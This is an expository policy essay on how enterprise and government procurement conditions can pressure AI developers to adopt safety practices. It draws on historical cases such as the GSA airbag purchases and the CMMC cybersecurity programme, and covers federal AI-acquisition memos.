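# Enterprise and government procurement requirements as leverage over AI developers

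## How a buyer's conditions reach an AI developer

Procurement is how an organisation buys goods and services from outside suppliers. Large buyers often attach procurement conditions, which are requirements a supplier must accept or meet to win a contract, keep it or collect payment under it. McCrudden (2004) recounts in *Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes* that governments in Europe and North America were already using their contracts to address labour standards and unemployment in the nineteenth century. Some lawyers, officials and AI researchers now want to use procurement conditions to influence the companies that develop AI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of the leading developers, where the law makes demands of these companies at all, it generally requires some kind of safety and security policy but often doesn't specify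 the contents. A customer with a large budget can ask for more without waiting for new legislation.

Customers usually ask for terms that protect themselves, such as limits on the use of their data, guarantees of uptime and accuracy, and indemnity (a promise to cover their losses if somebody sues). A developer safety practice is something a developer does to prevent serious harm to people outside the contract. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents, delaying a release, and securing the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who holds them run it). Buyers will clearly demand protection for themselves, but it is much less clear whether they will pay more or change suppliers to protect other people.

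### How an organisation buys AI

A formal purchase starts when a department decides it needs a tool and writes down what the tool should do. The buyer publishes a solicitation, often a request for proposals (RFP), and suppliers respond in writing. Evaluators compare the responses on cost and technical merit, and lawyers negotiate a contract with the winner. Someone is then supposed to monitor the supplier's performance until the contract ends and the buyer renews it or starts the process again.

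Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. One procurement specialist showed them the scoring of an earlier technology purchase. Ten evaluators gave each supplier between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the project team's qualifications, then met to choose three finalists for a live demonstration. Such a scorecard could also cover how the developer tests its models, but only if someone adds that criterion.

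Buyers and suppliers both tend to start from a template contract. All seven cities had one for technology purchases, with terms such as minimum data security and city ownership of any data the work produced. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. The cities also had to sign contracts before they could use paywalled systems, and several employees regretted the terms only after harms appeared. The next real chance to ask for different terms is at renewal, which can be years away. The average term was seven years in a set of more than 600 state contracts compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, and analysed in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026).

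Most AI in the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied never went through the full sequence. Employees could buy cheap tools with a government purchasing card, sign up for free ones, accept donations, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government had already negotiated. More than four in five of the state contracts that Kim and Kesari analysed came through a single cooperative purchasing programme, in which one lead state negotiates terms that the others can adopt. If the lead state leaves out a condition, dozens of other states may go without it.

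The US federal government can buy AI through several routes, and the route largely determines who writes the terms. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, describes them in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Under the rules for commercial products, Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the agency starts from the supplier's standard terms, including the acceptable use policy, which is the developer's published rules on how its models may be used. The agency can ask for more, but the supplier has to agree and often wants something in return. An agency that orders from the catalogue of the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office, gets the terms that office negotiated. Part 15 of the same regulation leaves the most room for tailored terms, but agencies tend to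 avoid it for AI because it is slow. "Other transactions", which fall outside the regulation and cover research and prototypes, contain whatever terms the two sides agree on. Many agencies instead switch on an AI feature in office software they already license, and to get better AI terms they would have to reopen the whole software deal.

Buyers often have no contract with the developer and buy instead through a cloud company, a reseller or an integrator (a firm that combines other companies' products into one system). A city that buys a chatbot from a small software firm may be using a large developer's model under an agreement the city has never read. For a buyer's condition to reach the developer, the contract needs a flow-down clause, which requires the main contractor to pass the condition on to its own suppliers. Without one, rights and restrictions are scattered across several agreements.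 Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the developer's own agreement with the government may then not determine how the model is used in the field, because a separate commercial agreement between the developer and the integrator governs that use.

### Where a buyer can apply pressure

Procurement law is generally based on the idea that the buyer has power over its suppliers. Under this logic, as Sanchez-Graells describes it in *Regulating public and private interactions in public sector digitalisation through procurement*, the buyer sets the tender requirements, excludes companies that don't meet them and dictates the terms of the contract. The money the buyer spends gives it further leverage.

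Eligibility requirements are the bluntest way for a buyer to impose conditions. A supplier that lacks a required certificate or test report cannot bid, but the buyer also loses that bidder, and a strict enough rule may leave nobody to buy from. Scoring is gentler, since a supplier can make up lost points elsewhere. If safety carries 5 points out of 100 and price carries 40 (an illustrative split), a company that does nothing about safety can still win by cutting its price. Contract terms bind the winner after the award, but the buyer can enforce them only if somebody notices a breach. The buyer can also hold back a payment until the supplier delivers required items such as test results. Termination is the last resort, and a buyer who needs the system every day will hesitate to end the contract.

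All five depend on a clear requirement, a way to check it, a credible alternative supplier, and a buyer willing to accept the drawbacks of insisting.

It is hard to write a buyer's conditions clearly. *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges* (Sanchez-Graells, 2024) gives the example of accuracy. Everyone agrees that a public agency's software should be accurate, but no single figure, such as 90%, suits every use. The buyer has to decide over what period to measure accuracy, how many wrong outputs in a row to tolerate, and what the supplier must do when the system falls short. It has to revisit these questions for as long as the system runs. A clause such as "The developer shall test for dangerous capabilities" leaves at least as many questions open.

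To check suppliers' answers, a buyer needs staff who can interpret them. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked suppliers for a standard measure of statistical fit but could not tell whether the reported number was good. Suppliers measured performance on their own private datasets, which made their results hard to compare, and some refused to answer, saying the information was proprietary.

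In the same interviews, some cities could give up software with AI features they disliked, and others could not. One city disliked the AI notetaker in Zoom, the video-calling service, and stopped paying for Zoom. Other cities found unwanted AI features in enterprise software they could not do without, and struggled to turn them off. An IT director whom the researchers call Rebecca rejected a supplier that would not disclose basic facts about its model's performance. She could do so because her city required an AI review before purchase. Reviewers elsewhere had no such power, and purchases often went ahead anyway.

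### Four kinds of condition

Conditions on AI suppliers fall into four kinds, which differ in whom they protect.

- Data protection and security. The supplier may not train its models on the customer's data, for example. Some suppliers would not tell the cities whether they did this.
- Reliability. A city might set a ceiling on the share of wrong answers that a chatbot gives residents. (One city bought a chatbot without the subject of false answers ever coming up.)
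- Fair treatment of people affected by the buyer's own use. An agency can ask for error rates broken down by demographic group, or for independent audits of a system that judges claimants. Michigan's contract for its unemployment-insurance software included no meaningful terms of this sort, Kim and Kesari report, and the software went on to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, wrongly in 93% of cases.
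- Developer safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require an independent audit of the developer before they buy AI for high-stakes fields such as health and defence. The auditors might rerun the developer's own tests for dangerous abilities and confirm that it followed its rules for deciding on a release.

Kim and Kesari sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions. Transparency terms, such as audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3%, cybersecurity 3.0%, and fairness and accountability 2.4%. None of these categories corresponds to developer safety practices. A right to audit how a benefits system performs, for example, would not cover how a developer protects its model weights.

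Suppose a hospital group pays extra so that a developer will test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. The hospital group pays the whole extra price, while every other customer gets the same safer model without paying extra. If the tests prevent an attack, the benefit goes to the people who would have been hurt, nearly all of them strangers to the hospital group.

### When it pays a developer to comply

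Now take the developer's side. A practice would cost it C a year. Its yearly revenue is R, its profit margin is m, and a share s of the revenue comes from buyers who attach the condition. Those buyers may or may not mean it, so let q be the chance that they enforce, in the sense that they really do take their money away if the developer refuses. Refusal then costs the developer q × s × m × R in expected profit, and adopting the practice pays if

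q × s × m × R > C.

If, for illustration, R is $20 billion, s is 2%, m is 50% and q is 25%, the left side is $50 million. The developer should accept any condition that costs less than that and refuse more expensive ones. A release delay that loses 5% of a year's revenue would cost $1 billion in sales and $500 million in profit. To justify that delay at the same margin and chance of enforcement, s would have to be at least 20%.

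Audits look very different. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers loose estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited check lasting weeks or a few months, $1 million or more for a longer one that rests mainly on direct evidence, and several million dollars a year for continuous access. At the margin and odds above, a practice that costs $1 million a year breaks even once $8 million of sales depends on it. A single mid-sized customer could plausibly pay for that. (The fee is not the full cost, though. The developer also gives up staff time, and a bad finding may oblige it to do something expensive.)

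This inequality is crude. It leaves out any other benefit the developer gets from being safer, and any penalty for refusal beyond the lost contract. It also leaves out a third option, which is to agree to the condition and then not meet it. An attestation, the supplier's own signed statement that it meets a requirement, takes almost no effort to produce. If buyers cannot tell a true attestation from a false one, a developer that skips the practice keeps their business, and q for the practice itself falls towards zero.

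Buyers have much more leverage when many of them ask for the same thing, because the developer pays C only once, however many ask. Ten such customers with 2% of revenue each bring s to 20%, where the release delay just breaks even. If enforcement were certain, 5% would be enough. Sharma and Adler (2024) argue in *The Power of the Collective Purse*, with the GovAI Coalition in mind, that local governments have little bargaining power alone but can gain it by acting together. The city of San José launched the coalition in 2023 to share questionnaires and contract language, and it now has members in about 900 government agencies. Their revenue shares add up only if they ask for the same thing, however, and most of the cities in the Johnson interviews planned to pick out the items that mattered most to them.

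Buyers also face a free-rider problem, which *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes formally. In its setup, one developer sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms add safety training of their own and compete for customers. The firms bear all the losses from accidents, so the developer gains from safety only through the higher fees that a safer model can command. Since every firm uses the same model, the return on the developer's safety training grows with the number of firms. But in each negotiation the developer captures only part of the value it has created.

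Tsoy's equations give the size of the shortfall. If the firms pay a flat subscription on top of usage costs, and still find it worthwhile to add training of their own, the developer's level of safety training is φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit. Here φ is the developer's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and ρ measures how well its general training carries over to each firm's particular task. If both were one half, for example, the developer would provide a quarter of the level that maximises joint profit. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but they don't when each bargains separately. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. The gap is probably wider for catastrophic risks, because most of the people at risk are not customers of anyone in the chain.

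A developer can sometimes meet a buyer's conditions more cheaply by building a separate version for that buyer, but then other users don't benefit. Suppose extra monitoring would cost $100 million across all of a developer's products and $10 million on a separate version for the government. With $50 million at stake, the developer builds the separate version. The government gets what it asked for, but people exposed to the other 98% of the business are no safer. Data-handling rules, filters and hosting arrangements are easy to confine to one customer. Securing only one customer's copy of the weights would achieve nothing, because a thief could steal another copy. Delaying a release for a single customer would leave that customer with the older model while everyone else used the new one.

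### Regulation by contract

The US military is the world's largest single customer, with a yearly budget of $916 billion. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that its standards shape how suppliers behave, much as Walmart's and Apple's requirements shape labour conditions and product quality in their supply chains. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) likewise describes Pentagon requirements as de facto rules that can spread beyond military systems. Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021), in *Procurement as AI Governance*, treat procurement as "soft law": companies adapt to what governments ask of them, and the example may then spread good practice through the rest of the industry. Contracts are also quick to use, since, as Kim and Kesari note, states can add clauses under existing powers. They also note that the same few suppliers win many of the contracts,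 so a principle settled in one deal can carry over to the next.

How far a practice spreads should depend on whether one version of the product is cheaper than two, which will vary by practice. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. There is also little direct evidence. Cusenza (2025) observes in *From Policy to Practice* that scholars widely agree that procurement is a powerful lever for shaping government's use of AI, but have largely overlooked whether the contracts work in practice.

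The main objection is that a contract is a poor substitute for a law because it binds only the parties who signed it. Tillipman adds that bilateral agreements lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes, and that enforcement usually comes after the event. In an ordinary federal contract dispute, the supplier must keep performing and seek a remedy, usually money, later. She is writing about surveillance and autonomous weapons, where the developer wants to restrain the government, but a contract also binds only its signatories when the government wants to restrain the developer.

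The purchasing officers who negotiate contracts have no mandate to make public policy and often have little technical knowledge, so policy choices can pass to the supplier without anyone deciding that they should. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* gives an example from the legal scholars Mulligan and Bamberger, in which a state bought software for use in criminal sentencing and the company that sold it appears to have decided how the software should account for gender.

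Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, calls the British version of regulation by contract a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a plausible but wrong answer. The legal scholar Orla Lynskey, reviewing the article for Jotwell, identifies two assumptions that fail. The first is that a purchasing office can discipline both the supplier and the department that will use the system, even though its normal job is to serve that department. The second is that the public buyer makes the rules and the supplier follows them. But without detailed official guidance, the buyer falls back on industry standards, and the supplier decides what those mean in practice. The government has even less leverage when it buys on ordinary commercial terms. It is then "just another customer" (Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog) and badly placed to make a developer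 disclose how it trained its model.

These complaints are not equally strong. Missing expertise has a partial remedy, since a buyer can require an audit by people who understand the technology. The buyer then only needs to check that the audit took place and that the auditor was competent and independent. A missing mandate has no similar remedy, and no contract clause can influence a developer that does not want the buyer's money. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which favours audit requirements in government purchasing, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise selling to businesses or releasing products at all.

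## Earlier purchases that tried to change an industry: airbags and defence cybersecurity

The US government bought cars before it regulated their design. In August 1964 Congress barred federal agencies from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices that the General Services Administration (GSA) specified. GSA already had the power to write such specifications, but it had asked only for equipment that carmakers were already selling. The carmakers' trade association opposed the law, testifying that recognised standards existed and that new ones would cause duplication and needless expense.

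This reflected a belief that customers would not pay for safety. Bunch and Kubacki (1978), in *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements*, describe an industry that thought safety depressed sales, spent almost nothing on safety research, and doubted that it could recover the cost of safer designs. Carmakers generally preferred to talk about educating drivers.

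### The 1965 standards for government cars

In June 1965 GSA published 17 standards for the 1967-model cars it would buy. They included padded dashboards, seat-belt anchorages, impact-absorbing steering wheels, dual brake systems and exhaust controls. Most of these protected the people in the car, who would usually be government staff, but the exhaust controls benefited the wider public.

Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer campaigning for safer cars, complained that GSA had let company engineers comment on the final draft until the printing deadline, and that the result mostly endorsed optional equipment the companies already offered.

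Even so, some of the features soon appeared on ordinary cars. General Motors (GM) announced in February 1966 that all its 1967 models would have dual brakes and a steering column that collapses in a crash. Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* described GM as racing to stay a step ahead of federal regulators. Ford, by contrast, planned to keep its rigid steering shaft, which already met GSA's standard because it sat well below the rim of the wheel.

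It is hard to say how much of GM's decision was due to GSA. At a Senate hearing that month, the head of the National Safety Council said that the GSA standards were prompting changes in all vehicles. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired the hearing, flatly disagreed and asked whether the carmakers would have gone along if the Senate had not called them to testify. Carmakers had also been working on energy-absorbing steering columns for years before any federal rule required one.

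GSA's purchasing standards had a clearer effect through regulation. A 1966 law created the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and gave it very little time to write rules for every new car, so the agency borrowed from GSA. Bunch and Kubacki list 22 standards in the first set, 16 of which derived wholly or partly from GSA's purchasing standards. For example, GSA wrote performance tests for steering columns in government vehicles, and the regulator extended those requirements to all passenger cars from January 1968 (NHTSA, 1981).

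The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later compared crashes involving older and newer cars in North Carolina and New York. Cars from the 1966 to 1968 model years had 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries than earlier models, and those from 1969 and 1970 had 25 to 30 percent fewer. GAO roughly estimated that the improvements introduced from 1966 to 1970 saved about 28,000 lives by the end of 1974. GSA deserves only part of the credit, because about 30 states already required front seat belts by the 1966 model year and the largest gains came after federal rules applied to everyone.

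The government's business then proved to be worth little to the carmakers. For ten years Congress had barred the government from paying more than $1,500 wholesale for a sedan, while dealers generally paid more than $1,900 for the intermediate-sized kind it bought. When GSA asked for 3,177 sedans in early 1968, only American Motors bid, instead of the usual three or four companies. *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* (Walberg, 1968) reported that Ribicoff suspected an unpublicised boycott by Ford, GM and Chrysler. The article ran in a fleet-trade magazine and sided with the companies, but the numbers support the simpler explanation that the government had added safety requirements without adding money, and the companies had better customers. GSA began to consider smaller cars, and even foreign ones.

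After NHTSA took over rule-writing, GSA stopped setting vehicle standards ahead of the market. In 1970 the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, urged GSA to resume setting standards for government vehicles above the legal minimum, so that NHTSA could learn from the results.

### The airbag order

GSA also tried to use its purchases to change the car industry in the 1980s. In 1969, federal regulators had first proposed a rule that would lead to airbags. In 1981 the Reagan administration revoked a requirement for automatic crash protection, which carmakers could have met with airbags or self-fastening seat belts. The Supreme Court ruled the revocation unlawful in 1983. Most American carmakers opposed airbags. Lee Iacocca, who ran Chrysler, wrote in his 1984 autobiography that he had been speaking out against them for almost twenty years.

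Nader lobbied Gerald Carmen, the head of GSA, to buy some cars with airbags for the government fleet, which had about 84,000 vehicles. According to Nader, in *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer*, GM opposed GSA's specification and Ford was willing to meet it. Ford was the only bidder.

The order was for 5,000 1985 Ford Tempos, each with a driver's-side airbag. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) puts the extra cost at an estimated $1,050 per car, or $5.25 million in total. NHTSA covered this from its own budget, so GSA paid only the price of ordinary cars. The Defense Department bought another 300. In 1987 GSA ordered 1,500 more. The Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* puts the total price of that order at $12 million, or $8,000 for each complete car.

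The government had brought the cost of complying, C in the developer's choice set out earlier, close to zero. Ford had to believe only that the government would pay the bill, not that safety would sell. GM could also afford to refuse, because 5,000 cars at the 1987 price were worth about $40 million in sales, a small amount for a company of its size.

The $1,050 price was for a small batch. Supporters of airbags expected mass production to bring the cost of protecting the whole front seat below $300. The government was paying partly for the airbags and partly to get somebody to start making them. Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole was open about this. In *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985), she hoped the programme would encourage manufacturers to sell airbags to anyone who wanted one, and that private companies would order them for their own fleets.

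Checking the airbags was easy. The supplier had to test its system before delivery, and NHTSA compared the test data with federal safety standards. Once the cars were on the road, accidents tested the airbags in use.

*Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) presents NHTSA's record of crashes involving the Tempos and 539 police cars that the agency had fitted with airbags. The bags inflated in 167 crashes, and none of the people in those cars suffered a severe or critical injury. NHTSA knew of no case in which a bag had failed to inflate as designed. Two bags inflated without a collision, both in parked, empty cars, and the makers changed the designs. One driver died, in a Tempo that hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles per hour. The crash destroyed the electrical system before the sensors could act, and no airbag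 could have made it survivable.

GAO had warned that these fleets were too small to measure how many deaths and injuries airbags prevent. The fleets could still show whether the industry could produce airbags, whether the bags stayed reliable in daily use, and whether drivers would accept them. This evidence was useful while carmakers were still arguing about whether to install airbags.

### How much the purchase did

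Ford then offered the system to commercial fleets on the Tempo and its sister model, the Topaz. Insurers including Travelers, Allstate and State Farm bought some. By about 1986, roughly 9,000 of these cars had airbags, and more than half of those belonged to the government. *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, an engineering paper on the Ford design, explains that several key components came from an experimental programme in 1981, so the government's purchase did not create the technology.

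Chrysler, still led by Iacocca, then reversed its position. Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988) reports that the company was making driver airbags standard on six car lines. Supporters of the GSA order said it had started the competition that led to the reversal.

Regulation is at least as good an explanation for the spread of airbags. In July 1984, before Ford had delivered any Tempos to GSA, Dole signed a rule that required driver airbags or automatic seat belts in all cars by 1989, as Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004) recounts. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed seat-belt laws that met certain criteria, but too few did, so the requirement stood. Congress later removed the choice and required airbags in cars and light trucks by September 1998.

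The rule also cannot fully explain why carmakers moved towards airbags, because it let them choose automatic belts instead. Ford's experience with the fleet cars probably helped, as did a New York law that made insurers give discounts for airbags. Luxury buyers may have mattered more than either. By early 1988 nearly 300,000 cars on American roads had driver airbags, and most of them were Mercedes. The government's 6,800 Tempos made up about 2 percent of that total.

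No study separates the effects of purchasing and law on the later spread of airbags. The timing suggests that the purchase played a modest role. It gave one American manufacturer a reason to start production, and it produced a good safety record that opponents had to answer. Regulation then spread airbags to every new car. This pattern may be fairly common in car safety. Mashaw and Harfst, two legal scholars who have followed NHTSA since its early years, find that since the 1990s the agency has largely required carmakers to spread existing technology instead of forcing them to invent it, which means somebody else has to pay for the first few thousand units.

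The order is good evidence that a government will pay an extra $1,050 a car to protect its employees and encourage a market. Because the airbags protected the government's own drivers, the order is weaker evidence that a buyer will pay to protect strangers, although Dole clearly had the wider public in mind.

### Private buyers and green buildings

Construction provides better evidence on whether private buyers follow a government's example. In the 2000s, some Californian cities began requiring their own new buildings to meet LEED, a standard for environmentally sound design run by the US Green Building Council. Private developers did not have to comply.

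Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, tested whether cities' green purchasing rules led to more green private buildings. A city whose residents care about the environment will probably have more of these buildings with or without a purchasing rule, so they matched cities that had adopted a policy with similar cities that had not, and followed both groups over time. They also used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on differences in policy not caused by local demand for green buildings.

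The policies raised private adoption of LEED, partly because they led local suppliers to invest in green-building expertise. A developer who wants a LEED building needs architects and contractors who know the standard, but they have little reason to learn it until someone wants such a building. A city that commits to LEED for its own projects gives them a reason, and private developers can then hire them. Simcoe and Toffel conclude that government purchasing can speed up adoption of a new standard when several kinds of private adopter have to make investments that depend on one another.

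AI auditing has a similar problem, because few auditors will train for the work until buyers order it, and few buyers will demand audits until someone can perform them. The comparison is limited, though, because the private property developers who followed the cities also stood to benefit from LEED buildings, which can save energy and attract tenants. A company that buys access to an AI model benefits much less from the developer's efforts to stop a stranger from misusing it.

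### Defence contractors and their own word

The Pentagon cannot check whether a contractor keeps its passwords safe as easily as a fleet manager can check a steering wheel for an airbag. Yet contractors hold a great deal of "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not secret, and foreign intelligence services want it.

Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle this information have had to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The requirements include limiting who can log in to a system, keeping records of activity on it, and reporting incidents. In most cases the Pentagon relied on contractors' own statements that they complied, and nobody inspected their systems.

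The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors it had audited did not consistently use the security controls their contracts required, including basic ones such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). A contractor that lies about its security can be sued for fraud under the False Claims Act, but only if someone discovers the lie.

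The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. At Level 1, for less sensitive information, contractors assess themselves. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements and was to involve an outside assessor for many contractors. Level 3, for high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers, adds further controls and an assessment led by the government.

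CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* describes how an outside assessor at Level 2 reads a company's policies and technical records, interviews employees, and tests a selection of the security measures to see whether they are in place. A company without a required Level 2 certificate could not compete for the contract. In principle this is the strongest condition a buyer can set, since it combines an eligibility requirement with an independent check.

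Many contractors objected from the start that the programme was too complicated and would be expensive for small businesses, subcontractors and companies new to defence work, according to DefenseScoop. The Pentagon reorganised it as CMMC 2.0 and spent several years writing the rules. Phase I began on November 10, 2025, and let contractors assess themselves. Phase II, with the outside assessors, was due on November 10, 2026.

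In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that a Level 2 assessment by an outsider would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, compared with about $37,000 for a self-assessment. An outside assessment therefore added about $67,000. The full $105,000 comes to $35,000 a year, and a company with a profit margin of 10% (an illustrative figure) would need $350,000 of defence sales a year to cover it. A large manufacturer could easily absorb that cost, but it could well drive a small workshop that makes a few parts for the navy out of defence work.

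These estimates did not include the cost of the security controls. The Pentagon reasoned that contractors had already promised to have the controls in place, so the new rule added only the cost of proving it. That was fair for companies that had kept their promise, but the others would now face a large bill for years of neglected security all at once. Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of company the complaints about cost came from.

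### The halt of July 2026

The Department of War (the Pentagon's new name for itself) suspended Phase II on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) reports that the official reasons included "prohibitive compliance costs", bureaucratic burdens that delayed new equipment, and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". The department also asked companies which controls reduce risk and which only create paperwork, so it may change the security requirements as well as how it checks compliance.

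The suspension paused assessments that were already under way. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains that contracts can now require only self-assessment, and that officials had to amend current contracts and solicitations that demanded more. Contractors must still follow NIST SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents, but for now the Pentagon is again relying on them to assess their own security.

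A task force had 60 days, until mid-September, to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures" (quoted in McGuireWoods, *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review*, 2026). The review was to favour speed and lower barriers for small companies and newcomers.

The shortage of assessors deserves more attention than the complaints about paperwork. An audit requirement can exclude a secure company because no auditor is free before the bidding closes. Phasing the requirement in over several years was supposed to prevent this, but assessors had to invest in training and staff relying on a deadline that contractors hoped would be postponed. The Pentagon's commitment turned out to be less firm than that of the Californian cities, where the buyer's commitment came with investment in expertise.

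The halt may also weaken the next attempt. Contractors that bought an assessment early spent money that slower competitors have so far saved, and anyone who remembers this will be inclined to wait when the Pentagon next announces a deadline. This lowers q, the chance of enforcement in the earlier formula, so the Pentagon would have to put more money at stake to get the same result.

The Pentagon never ran Phase II because it wasn't willing to accept fewer bidders, slower purchases and a great many unhappy suppliers. Nobody knows how much more secure its contractors would have become, so the case doesn't show that audits can't work as a purchasing condition.

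### The end of the software attestation

A second federal security condition, which required much less, had ended six months earlier. Two memos from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that producers could use a standard form from March 2024. If a producer could not sign for its product, the agency had to ask OMB for more time to keep using the software, so even a company that admitted it fell short would not lose the customer at once.

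OMB withdrew both memos on January 23, 2026. It called the system "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). OMB also said the mandate had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs.

Not everyone in the industry had found it a burden. SAFECode, an industry group for software security, was instead concerned that the form covered only some of the practices in the federal framework it was based on. Its executive director, Lipner, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the full framework anyway and produce the evidence through its normal work.

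If Lipner is right, companies with good security practices had to change little to sign the form. Its value therefore depended on whether it changed what other companies did, and a signature alone is weak evidence of that. The condition was otherwise well aimed. A software company generally writes one version of its product, so a safer way of writing code for the government would have protected every other customer too.

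### Section 1513

Congress has meanwhile told the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. The instruction is in Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The section's title mentions both physical security and cybersecurity. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that the department must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements, and that the law encourages it to work with companies and universities.

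The law's definition of covered AI includes the model weights and source code, as well as the data, methods and software used to develop the system, according to *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The law therefore covers protecting weights from theft. The framework is to focus on highly capable systems that attackers would most want to obtain, and to give them protection in line with that for national security systems. The Pentagon must also amend its contract rules to require contractors to follow the framework's best practices.

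Unlike most purchasing conditions on AI, this one could change the developer's own security. Congress wrote it to protect the military, and Lawfare describes the standards as a way to reduce risks to the department from its own adoption of AI. But if the Pentagon buys the same model as everyone else, securing only its copy would be useless, so others would benefit from the rule too. A developer that trains a separate model for defence work could perhaps apply the stricter security only to that model.

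Congress also told the Pentagon to build the framework as an extension of its existing cybersecurity programmes, including CMMC. Seven months later the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments. The Pentagon could still write demanding rules for AI developers and check compliance in some other way. If it extends CMMC as it has stood since July 2026, developers would assess how well they protect their own model weights and report their own compliance.

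Frontier AI developers' security is harder to assess than that of the machine shops. An assessor can look up whether a small company uses multifactor authentication, but judging whether a frontier developer could keep a foreign intelligence service away from its weights takes far rarer skills, and the Pentagon has already run short of people for the easier job. But it would need to inspect only a handful of leading developers, compared with many thousands of contractors, and companies of that size could easily afford the assessments.

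Employees can also steal or leak a model. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Jackson proposed in June 2026, would have the Pentagon give AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats and espionage within 180 days of the amendment becoming law.

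## The White House budget office's memos on buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which withdrew the software attestation in January 2026, also writes the rules that most federal agencies follow when they buy AI. OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President. It prepares the president's budget and oversees how agencies carry out his policies. Its memos instruct the heads of those agencies but do not bind suppliers. According to a footnote in OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), usually known as M-24-18, the memo governs only agencies' own purchases and creates no obligations for contractors. An instruction binds a supplier only if an agency makes it a clause in the contract. An agency that leaves the clause out has disobeyed the White House, but the supplier is not in breach of its contract.

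The Biden administration's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-24-18 in September 2024. It required agencies, as far as practicable, to make suppliers report serious AI incidents, normally within 72 hours. Agencies buying general-purpose generative AI for wide use also had to obtain the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. OMB encouraged them to ask for tests covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. The red-teaming rule generally applied to solicitations from March 23, 2025. The Trump administration replaced the whole memo eleven days later, on April 3, so few suppliers can have signed contracts under that rule.

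### The general rules for buying AI

The replacement, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers AI systems and services that agencies buy, including AI inside a larger system. It exempts common commercial products that merely contain some AI. Agencies decide whether a product is exempt by considering whether the public can readily buy it and whether it has substantial uses other than AI. A word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling is probably exempt unless people use it mainly for its AI. Because so many agencies get their AI through office software, the exception may cover much of their everyday AI use.

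OMB also exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems, most purchases for research, and AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work.

The rules on government data are the firmest. Contracts must permanently prohibit the supplier from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's nonpublic inputs or the resulting outputs without the agency's explicit consent. The supplier may collect and keep agency information only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it. The contract must also state who owns which intellectual property.

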